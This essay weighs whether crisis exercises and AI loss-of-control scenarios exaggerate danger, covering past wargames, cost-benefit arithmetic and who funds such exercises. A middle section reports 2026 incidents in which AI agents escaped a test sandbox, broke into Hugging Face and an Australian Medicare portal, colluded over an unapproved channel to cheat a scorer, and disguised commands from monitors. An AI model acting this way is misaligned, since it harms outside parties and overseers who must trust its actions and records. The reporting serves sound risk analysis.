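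Summarizing the results in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) concede that the problem was hypothetical and that industry might fix the weaknesses by itself. They also report that players took the threat far more seriously as they learned about it and debated it. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the players had learned of a real danger or only found it more vivid. By 1998, *Strategic Information Warfare Rising*, by Molander, Wilson and colleagues, offered a framework for a first national action plan.

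### Cyber ShockWave

In another exercise, on 16 February 2010, ten former officials played the National Security Council, this time on television. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, organised the event. According to TaoSecurity's *Reaction to Cyber Shockwave* (2010), Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and the centre's security group created it. Converge Digest reported that CNN broadcast it under the title "We Were Warned".

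In the scenario, a free basketball app has infected smartphones across the country. The phones send a video of Russian soldiers to everyone in their owners' contact lists, and the network fails for 20 million people, then 30 million. Next, an attack on an electricity-trading platform blacks out much of the eastern United States, already hit by a heatwave, a hurricane and explosions at two substations.

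*Cyber ShockWave*, the Bipartisan Policy Center's official report on the exercise, describes players who worried far more about doing too little than too much. They decided that the president might have to nationalise utilities and call out the National Guard. The report calls for clearer legal authority, including over the "seizure or quarantine of private data, devices, or networks", and suggests requiring up-to-date malware protection on every device that connects to an American network. Symantec and SMobile Systems, which both sold such protection, were among the partners that gave the project support and guidance. SMobile's chief technology officer was one of the experts consulted on the scenario. The panel later presented its conclusions at a Capitol Hill briefing.

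Marcus Sachs, who directed a centre that monitors internet attacks, sat in the studio audience and came away disappointed. In *Cyber Shockwave*, Sachs (2010) considered a cascade of failures from phones to power stations possible but not likely. He noticed that the map used to show the failing electricity grid was a map of highways, and he complained that the players took until the second hour to notice that private companies run the country's networks. He feared that viewers would think the scenario was real and that only the government could save them.

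One of his readers thought the organisers deserved credit for letting the public watch officials rehearse at all. Viewers saw how quickly experienced people turned to emergency powers, which a private exercise would have hidden. Several other readers found that speed more frightening than the cyberattack.

### Oil ShockWave

Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), which campaigns to reduce American dependence on oil, held the Oil ShockWave exercise with the National Commission on Energy Policy in June 2005. SAFE was open about its aims in testimony to Congress, where it spoke of compelling leaders and the public "to act now". The testimony is reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *U.S. House meeting on terrorist threats to energy security*.

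The simulated crisis begins with unrest in Nigeria that keeps about 600,000 barrels a day off the market. A few weeks later, an explosion hits a Saudi gas plant and al-Qaida also strikes (Dudley 2005, *Simulation Shows Turmoil Likely from Oil Shocks*). In their press release, which the blogger chelidon reposted in *Oil Shocks*, the organisers stressed that losing less than 4% of the world's supply was enough to send the price of oil to $161 a barrel.

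The players had few good options once the oil was gone, and the sponsors treated this as an argument for acting earlier. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who led a second edition in 2007, said the exercise showed the importance of prevention and called for a national policy to reduce oil dependence (Securing America's Future Energy, *Oil ShockWave Underscores Dangers of U.S. Oil Dependence*). The sponsors had reached that view before anyone played. Grumet recalls in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2006) that the commission had opened its December 2004 report with a chapter on oil security.

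A game about a sudden shortage is also bound to make long-term remedies look good, because players have no time to build a fleet of efficient cars during the crisis. But the game can't show which remedy is best. Someone who wanted more domestic drilling could have drawn the opposite lesson from the same crisis.

The organisers were right to expect expensive oil. When they began planning, a barrel cost about $40, and they worried that the game's opening price of $58 was absurdly pessimistic. By the time of the game, the real price was above $59. A Townhall column (2011) on a third edition called $100 oil "all-too-familiar". An audience member who had also attended in 2005 said the players' conclusions hadn't changed, and the columnist saw no real progress on policy in between, so three editions with famous players evidently weren't enough to win the policy.

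### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sponsors don't always want to frighten people. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a wargame meant to show how well American forces could fight with new technology. Congress had required the exercise, and 13,500 service members took part. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a country resembling Iraq or Iran. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account.

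Van Riper attacked first, using missiles, low-flying aircraft and speedboats packed with explosives, and sank 19 American ships within about ten minutes. The controllers refloated the ships. They later forbade him to shoot down the aircraft carrying American troops, and ordered him to put his air defences in the open, where the Americans could easily destroy them. He gave up his command after six days, and the American side went on to achieve most of its aims.

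His own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), lists the controllers' interventions. The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship, and he writes that they had worked backwards from the number of ships the Americans needed to continue. For a time, the night rules let American ground forces start a fight but did not let his forces do so. The Americans also fired 67 more missiles of one type than they could have owned.

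The organisers had a reasonable defence for refloating the fleet. Real troops were available for only 36 hours to practise a landing, and ending the exercise when the fleet sank would have wasted their time. Van Riper had expected a reset himself, according to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*. Officials claimed too much, though, when they announced that the exercise had validated every major concept. A landing that the enemy isn't allowed to resist is useful practice, but it can't show that the landing would work. In its own final report, which the public didn't see for years, the command conceded that "the end state was scripted".

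The National Security Archive (2024), which obtains and publishes government documents, links the game's findings to the difficulties American forces met after invading Iraq in 2003. Some participants still learned from the game. B. B. Bell, the defeated American commander, became an advocate of giving planners a determined opposing team, and he estimates that he set up at least 20 of these teams. Zenko concludes that the exercise was highly useful, though it left the opposite impression from the one its sponsors wanted.

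The public knows all this because Van Riper complained and somebody leaked his email. When organisers write the scenario in advance, as in Dark Winter or RAND's games, they never have to overrule a player so visibly, because they can settle the result before the players arrive.

### Thirty years of one script

Lawson sees a script with a long history behind the AI companies' "day after" planning, in which disaster is inevitable, the public panics and politicians act too late. He traces the phrase to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had helped to change his views. RAND then turned "the day after" into a planning method, and Lawson follows the script through RAND's cyber games and Cyber ShockWave to television docudramas and sellers' marketing. He adds that such appeals to fear often backfire.

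Cyber ShockWave fits the script closely, including the public panic and the congressional leaders demanding sweeping action. RAND's games fit less well, because Molander and colleagues allowed that industry might solve the problem without a disaster. Lawson chose his examples to illustrate the pattern. Companies and agencies also hold many routine exercises, on tasks such as restoring backups, that CNN doesn't broadcast. A fair test would need a list of cyber exercises compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended.

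His best evidence comes from a 1996 RAND scenario in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. Iran and the United States were at war when he wrote in October 2026, and he judged cyberattacks Iran's least effective response so far. Smaller parts of the scenario have come true, however. In 2003, the Slammer worm disabled cash machines, an airline's ticketing system and Seattle's emergency phone line, and in 2015 hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine for several hours. The nationwide collapse of one system after another, which Sachs thought unlikely, has not happened.

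How much thirty quiet years prove depends on how likely the warnings implied a disaster was. If the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack were 10% a year, the chance of getting through 30 years without one would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or 4%. At 2% a year, it would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The record is therefore strong evidence against anyone who thought disaster was imminent throughout, and almost none against someone who feared a rare event. The older exercises seldom gave a probability or a date, which makes them hard to refute and also hard to learn from. The AI executives have been braver. Lawson cites a report that they expect a major attack within 6 to 12 months, so by October 2027 everyone will know whether it came.

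### What an absent catastrophe proves

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, critics say the organisers exaggerated, and the organisers can say their warnings worked. The risk may also have been high and the disaster avoided by luck. Years without a disaster can't settle the argument alone. If preparation had cut the yearly risk from 10% to 2%, those years would be just as likely as if the risk had been 2% all along.

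The smallpox vaccination programme stopped at 8% of its initial target, so those vaccinations can hardly explain why nobody attacked. Rose lists deterrence among the programme's stated purposes, and a growing stock of vaccine might have discouraged somebody. But Aum Shinrikyo had failed in the early 1990s, and al-Qaida seems not to have obtained a usable pathogen by late 2001, before the programme existed. This suggests that the scenario overstated what terrorists could do, at least at that time.

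Failed attempts are the most useful evidence, because successful preparation leaves a record of them. Smallpox reached Europe and North America repeatedly after the Second World War, and each outbreak ended. The danger was real, since people fell ill, and the records show how the disease spread and where it stopped. There is even more data on computer security. Leitenberg cites official estimates of up to 250,000 attacks on Defense Department computers in 1995, about 65% of them successful. Defences are probably improving if attacks continue and fewer succeed, but defenders can't take much credit if there are hardly any attacks.

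Comparing countries also helps. If two countries face similar attackers but only one prepares, similar results would suggest that the preparation made little difference. Such pairs are rare, and there may be none for a disaster that would affect the whole world.

Organisers can make the question easier to settle by publishing their predictions in advance. A company that expects a catastrophic cyberattack within a year could list the smaller attacks it expects first and the defences it thinks would stop them. If those attacks came and the defences held, a year without a catastrophe would be evidence of success, but if they never came, it would be evidence that the company had been wrong about the danger.

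## Whether loss-of-control scenarios exaggerate the danger

A scenario can exaggerate how likely a disaster is, how soon it could happen or how much harm it would do. Designers can get one of these badly wrong and the others about right. RAND's designers, for instance, gave Robot Insurgency a date and a death toll but didn't estimate how likely such an attack was. The organisers of the AI 2027 exercise make their strongest claim about timing, because the AI in their game improves on a published schedule.

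Critics tend to attack the mechanism and the likelihood of these scenarios together. Early in 2026, the retired US Army colonel Joe Buccino complained on RealClearWorld that people who predict an AI catastrophe never explain how it would happen. He was referring to viral essays and resignation letters, and the complaint doesn't fit crisis exercises, whose designers describe the mechanism in detail, including the hijacked cars. He also argued that AI "has no agency" and develops no goals of its own, so the danger comes from misuse, poor testing and bad incentives. That claim bears on how likely a loss of control is, and much more evidence for judging it became available within months.

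### What AI agents did in 2026

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and had isolated the test from the open internet. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to contain it before the two companies' security teams made contact.

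METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the test, and then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept it.

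In her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out more about the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined, an agent made it look as though it was running one command while it ran another. These were small and fairly obvious trials aimed at the scorer, but the same trick could mislead a person reading the record. The attack was useless for cheating because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to get around.

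A month earlier, another internal OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June the agent, which was supposed to be researching medical spending, failed to get non-public data from one agency. It then got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI told the Australian authorities 83 days later. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

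Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive that he was disappointed by the delay. Hollingworth (2026) adds in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

OpenAI wasn't the only company with such incidents. Anthropic's Claude hacked four companies' systems and Google's Gemini hacked three, according to Mapping Ignorance. The public didn't always hear about these incidents from the developers. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Fortune (2026) points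 out that no American law required disclosure, although the European Union's AI Act may have.

### From small breaches to a large one

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs. At that scale, the rate of breaches per run gives a very different impression from the total number. If, for illustration, one run in 100 million ended in a breach that did at least $1 million of damage, a company with 5 billion runs would have 50 such breaches.

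Working out the chance of a catastrophe from that number requires an assumption about how quickly incidents become rarer as they get bigger. A $1 trillion disaster is a million times as costly as a $1 million breach, which is six tenfold steps. If incidents become ten times rarer at each step, the expected number of trillion-dollar disasters over the same period is

50 ÷ 10⁶ = 0.00005

or a chance of about 0.005%. If they become only five times rarer at each step, it is

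50 ÷ 5⁶ ≈ 0.0032

or about 0.3%, more than 60 times as high. Nobody knows which assumption is closer, or whether large AI disasters would follow the pattern of small ones at all. A catastrophe might require abilities that no agent in the small incidents had. Unreported incidents make the starting number uncertain too.

The incidents do settle a narrower dispute, over whether AI agents would ever leave a test environment and attack outsiders without a human instruction. They have done so, and a scenario that begins with such an escape now has a precedent.

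### Poor instructions

Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at Georgia Tech, accepts that all these incidents happened but objects to the word "rogue". He argues on Mapping Ignorance that developers who don't specify the limits of what software may do should expect it to try every route to its goal. He calls this the "WarGames" problem, after the 1983 film, and says computer scientists have known about it for decades. His main worry is that talk of rogue agents plays down the companies' responsibility by suggesting they could have done little to prevent the breaches.

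The Hugging Face case gives him plenty of support. OpenAI chose to reduce the safeguards. It also set a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from that group. CSIRO's *AI Alignment* describes another case, in which Anthropic told agents that they were inside a simulation when they had mistakenly been given access to real systems. Calling those agents rogue would unfairly shift blame from the people who set up the test to the software.

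But missing instructions don't explain everything. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its working notes that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. The agent had therefore represented the limit in some form, but that didn't stop it. In a smaller example from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, an agent booking a gym class moved its user up the waiting list by cancelling somebody else's reservation. Adding rules may not solve the problem, because a developer can forbid that action but can't foresee every other route a capable agent might find.

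The danger is also roughly as great under Desai's description. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* similarly argues that obedience is the real threat, because software may do exactly what people ask "at scale and without mercy". Players who have to disconnect a water system need much the same plan whether the agent attacking it has strange aims or was given a badly written task.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players wanted to understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology because the organisers had told them nobody knew the agents' goals. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning, and worked out within weeks that the agents were trying to pass a test. A more realistic version of the scenario might give players such records and let them argue about whether to trust them.

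### The distance to the scenarios

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Vehicles, drones, robots, power and water, with similar attacks abroad | OpenAI's research systems, Hugging Face's servers and a few outside accounts | A statistics portal |
| Deaths | 26 in Los Angeles | None reported | None reported |
| Agents' apparent aim | Unknown | Passing a hacking test | Finding data on medical spending |
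| Containment | Agents still spreading a week later | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion; OpenAI later shut down the test | OpenAI found no sign of continuing access |

On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, the Medicare breach looks like a "deviation", the mildest degree of loss of control. The Hugging Face breach probably is too, because the models were running on OpenAI's computers and the company could stop the test. But that case is less clear. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion, and that same day the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

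These incidents differ from the worst scenarios in that people could still stop the agents. Before the Hugging Face breach, METR had collected 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. None involved effective steps by the agent to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. METR also judged that agents were far from able to run a hidden operation that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

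The July breach narrowed that gap, because hundreds of agents cooperated for days and some disguised their commands. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the breach "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". At the end of August she expected that agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within six months. She didn't predict a takeover by then, which would also require the agents to draw in newer models and weaken the company's security while the company and then governments came to depend on them. A takeover is less likely than a hidden presence alone because all of these steps would have to succeed.

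Her 50% is an impression of how much of the distance has been covered, not a probability, and nobody knows whether the second half is harder than the first. Still, she had examined the evidence closely and says it was far worse than she had expected. She also points out that these agents were hardly trying to hide from people. Later ones might, which could make the next warning harder to see, and that is a reason not to wait for a clearer one.

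The incidents offer much less support for the most severe scenarios. They show that agents can break into computer networks, which is the first step in Robot Insurgency, but none of the agents involved seized a factory or hurt anyone. The plausibility of an ending like the Paris game's, in which nobody survives, still rests on arguments about what future systems could do.

### How soon it could happen

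The best-known argument for a slower timetable is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without behaving like a separate species. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology. In lecture slides with the same title, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and that, on catastrophic risks, "we have work to do but we're on track".

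They have kept to this position as the models have improved. In May 2025 they argued on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that no capability threshold will produce sudden effects. A year later, discussing whether AI's risks call for extraordinary government intervention, they urged readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". They also warn against treating each new product as a turning point. In a guide on AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that people had moved towards their view because one OpenAI model, GPT-5, was disappointing. The same caution would apply to moving away from their view because of one breach, although by autumn 2026 there had been many.

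Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest about how quickly organisations adopt a technology. A hospital has to buy the system, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers, and none of this gets much faster when a laboratory releases a better model. Robot Insurgency depends on adoption too, because agents can only hijack robots and self-driving cars that people have already bought. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a runaway AI will have less to seize 18 months from now than it does in the more dramatic scenarios.

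Slow adoption can limit the harm an escaped AI system does, but it doesn't delay the escape from the laboratory. It offered no protection when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened before the public had access to the research model that did most of the damage. This is perhaps why people looking at the same technology can disagree so strongly about its timetable. Cotra is thinking about what happens inside AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking mostly about what happens when everybody else starts using those companies' products.

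Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) quoted several security specialists in July who expected freely downloadable models to match the Hugging Face attack within months, and who thought criminals could easily remove any safeguards. It also reported that defenders already had tools against many of the techniques, such as limits on what an agent can reach and logs of what it does. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, said organisations should be able to tell whether an AI is operating inside their network and shut it down fast. Exercises can sensibly rehearse these tasks, whatever one thinks of takeover scenarios.

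### Whether dramatic scenarios crowd out likelier harms

P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, thinks the fascination with AI launching nuclear weapons has distracted from more realistic dangers. His article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) opens with a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. He counts scores of similar projects, funded by millions of dollars in grants.

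Singer argues that no leader would let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because politicians trust their own judgement. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the Communist Party's leader alone. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to keep AI from making the decision, and Singer thinks this was easy because neither would have considered allowing it. Of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none concerned nuclear decisions.

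He would rather officials worried about how AI affects human decisions. Countries that fear falling permanently behind may race and feel less secure as a result. Deepfakes and faulty analysis can mislead leaders about what an enemy is doing. AI-guided hypersonic weapons could leave less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to an attack, instead of the traditional 15 to 30.

Singer's argument is persuasive against scenarios in which a government deliberately puts AI in charge of its missiles, but less so against those in which an AI system gains access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did on a much smaller scale. Some AI exercises also cover the dangers Singer considers likelier. Intelligence Rising is about an AI race, and in the first turn of Robot Insurgency the players may blame China for something it didn't do. To show that dramatic scenarios crowd out other work,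 Singer would also need evidence that the money or attention would otherwise have gone to the likelier dangers.

A 2023 editorial in Nature had made a broader version of the complaint, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asking for discussion of actual risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

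Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, all about either AI's existential threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper's style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study included all three questions.

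The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second study, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

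The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about present harms. They are less relevant to Singer's complaint, because a survey participant can rate both dangers highly, while a minister with one free afternoon or one research budget has to choose. They also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas an exercise lasts for hours. The headlines did make an existential catastrophe seem more possible without giving people much evidence for it, which is the effect that critics of alarmism worry about.

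Frightening people about extinction may not be effective campaigning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the scenario would involve them. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. An organiser who only wanted to alarm the public as much as possible would therefore have reason to choose a different scenario.

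### What a small chance is worth

Officials don't have to settle these disputes before deciding whether to prepare. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND make a milder case than the title suggests. They argue that national security leaders should prepare for an AI crisis whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. They note that the attacks of 11 September, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans, although officials could have foreseen many of the underlying trends. The examples are a little selective, since officials also foresee plenty of crises that never come, and preparing for all of them would be expensive.

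A simple rule helps to decide how much to spend:

most that preparation is worth = probability of the disaster × loss if it happens × share of the loss that preparation prevents

Take a disaster that would cost $1 trillion and a programme that would reduce the damage by a tenth. If the chance of the disaster is 1%, the programme is worth at most

0.01 × $1 trillion × 0.1 = $1 billion

If the chance is 0.01%, the limit falls to $10 million. Spending the full amount may not be justified, because the same money might prevent more harm elsewhere. But two officials whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold could both support spending the first $10 million.

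*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, argues that the larger a possible loss is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the probabilities, having argued on AI as Normal Technology in 2024 that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy and make speculation look like measurement. Their objection has some force. Hoes and Gilardi mention a much-quoted survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction, and there are no past extinctions by AI to check that estimate against.

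The rule can still be useful without a trusted probability, because an official can turn it around and ask how likely the disaster would have to be for a measure to pay. For a $10 million programme of the kind above, the answer is 0.01%. Now take a costly restriction, such as a law that delays the most capable AI systems. Suppose it would halve the chance of the same $1 trillion disaster but cost $100 billion in lost benefits. It pays only if the chance of the disaster is at least

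$100 billion ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.5) = 0.2

or 20%. An exercise that leaves officials thinking a disaster is possible may be enough to justify the programme, but it comes nowhere near justifying the law.

Preparation also tends to be useful against more than one danger. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report, treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, funded the report. Backup power reduces vulnerability to AI agents, hackers and hurricanes. A limit on advanced AI mainly reduces one threat, and if the fear proves mistaken, the medicines and growth the limit delayed are a real loss. Even people who think AI is a normal technology can support this kind of preparation, and Narayanan himself advises policymakers to "improve resilience".

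The comparison changes if the disaster is permanent. Backup generators don't help if everyone is dead, so preparation prevents almost none of the loss, and only measures that stop the disaster from happening are worth anything. The loss is also far larger. If it is put at $1,000 trillion, the same restriction is worth its cost at a probability of 0.02%. With a large enough loss, the rule justifies almost any policy, even when the probability is tiny. People who expect a strict, irreversible loss of control therefore have a consistent reason to prefer restrictions, but their case depends on that severity being real and on a probability that nobody can measure well.

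Some restrictions are modest enough to avoid most of this argument. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened the controls on its test systems and accepted slower research as a result. A rule requiring other companies to do the same would impose a far smaller burden than delaying advanced AI, and its supporters could cite an actual breach.

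## Who pays for the exercises and what they stand to gain

People tend to ask who is paying for a warning when the danger is hard to measure. Donors worried about AI have supported two of the best-known series of exercises, and AI companies and governments run their own. These sponsors have different aims, as do their critics.

### RAND's donors

Smith and colleagues name the donors who helped pay for the Robot Insurgency exercises. They include Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, as well as Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, two organisations that give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Founders Pledge, Longview and several smaller donors also contributed. RAND says it initiated the research independently and denies that donors influence its findings.

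The funding note gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the exercises would have gone ahead without the gifts. The reviewers Smith and colleagues thank also worked at RAND. Readers therefore have to take RAND's word for its independence, although they can check the published findings against the published scenario.

RAND had already faced questions about its money from Open Philanthropy, which in 2023 gave it $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. According to Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile commentary on Politico's reporting, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny was prominent in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good possible. In September 2023, he joined the five-member trust that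 Anthropic had set up to help govern the company.

Politico found that Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Fortune by Lazzaro, 2023). *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an edition of Politico's DFD newsletter, reported that some RAND employees worried their institution was being used to put the movement's ideas into policy.

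Much of the argument concerned President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. A letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's finding that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. It also says the order contains all six policy recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. RAND's spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. He also said RAND exists to research important topics and share the results (DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023)).

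This is good evidence that RAND influenced the order. It is much weaker evidence that donors influenced RAND, because Matheny and others at RAND were worried about AI before the grants arrived, and Open Philanthropy presumably funded them for that reason. RAND had also made its recommendations in public testimony. To show that the money changed RAND's conclusions, a critic would need to find a recommendation that RAND adopted or dropped after the grants.

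The exercises haven't always produced the results a donor worried about AI would want. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, some players favoured looser energy rules and more capital for AI companies, and the researchers published those views.

### A charity that owns a game

Intelligence Rising has had much less money. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their research funding came first from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, and later from a donation by Ramana Kumar. Clients paid for about half of the 43 games in the study, and facilitators often waived their fees even for those.

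The British charity Technology Strategy Roleplay now owns the game. It received about £232,000 in the 18 months to April 2024, according to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). Only £8,745 of that came from its charitable activities, which include running games for clients. Three philanthropic organisations gave £149,988 earmarked for a documentary film based on the charity's approach. One person gave £50,000, more than two-thirds of the remaining donations. The following year, the charity's income rose to £306,497, according to the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* page.

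These are small sums, and nobody seems to be getting rich. But the charity depends on funders who share its worries, since players' fees would not keep it going. Its stated aim is to educate the public and decision-makers about the effects and governance of transformative technologies. Its trustees say the workshops "underscore risks" from AI that could be catastrophic without careful governance.

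The charity also planned a paper on how well the game communicates catastrophic risks and changes players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. These are sensible things for a teacher to measure, but a game could score very well on them by convincing people of something false. A donor who wants to know whether the lesson is correct would have to fund different research.

Shahar Avin's several roles are a more obvious weakness than the size of any gift. He chairs the charity and is one of the designers who ran the games and then studied them. The charity doesn't pay him as a trustee, but he may receive facilitator's fees. He came to think AI was dangerous without anyone pressuring him.

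### The argument about a few donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the AI Panic newsletter, has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She argues that much of their money comes from a few donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count, they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt concludes the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she complains that journalists rarely mention these donors.

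David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He pointed to polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison is very weak evidence for his claim, since the two countries also differ in media, politics and recent economic growth. Sacks would need to show that Americans' distrust grew when the donors began spending, or grew most among people who had seen the donors' messages.

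Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg probably the best reply to Sacks. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires mostly talk about something else. If the donors had bought public opinion, we would expect people to share their fears. Adelstein also found the network more fragmented than Weiss-Blatt suggests, because organisations can share a vocabulary without coordinating. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also sees enormous potential in the technology.

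When a reader raised Weiss-Blatt's map on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the group's authors called accusations of panic and astroturfing (faking popular support) false. He pointed out that leading scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and much of the public, agree that the risks are real. This answers the charge that donors invented the concern, but it doesn't contradict Weiss-Blatt's account of who pays for the organisations, because a few donors can fund most of a field's institutions even if many people outside them share its worries.

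The narrower claim matters more for AI exercises, because if one or two foundations pay for most of the independent work on a subject, researchers who disagree with them may have trouble finding money for a rival exercise.

### What AI companies are rehearsing for

The AI companies don't need donors to fund their exercises. The executives in Curi's report imagine a disaster that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. They expect a wary public to turn against the technology and its leaders, including the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. They also assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down, but that lawmakers would struggle to do so because AI is so widespread in the economy and anyone can download capable models.

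The executives are trying to educate Congress even though they know regulation has no chance of passing for now. Members of Congress have already proposed a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and a compulsory kill switch, which some in the industry support. A company that has already explained to lawmakers why a pause would hurt the economy will be in a stronger position when they vote.

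OpenAI says it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable, but Curi observes that many top researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable. Both could be accurate, because a company can rehearse an incident as one possibility among several while its executives privately expect it.

Lawson compares such exercises to other corporate research that also serves as marketing. A security company's report on hackers, for example, may give customers useful information and also remind them to buy its software. He calls the companies' scenarios "unofficial" fiction, unlike the official fiction that governments commission, and says they appeal to fear to obtain a policy that benefits whoever tells the story.

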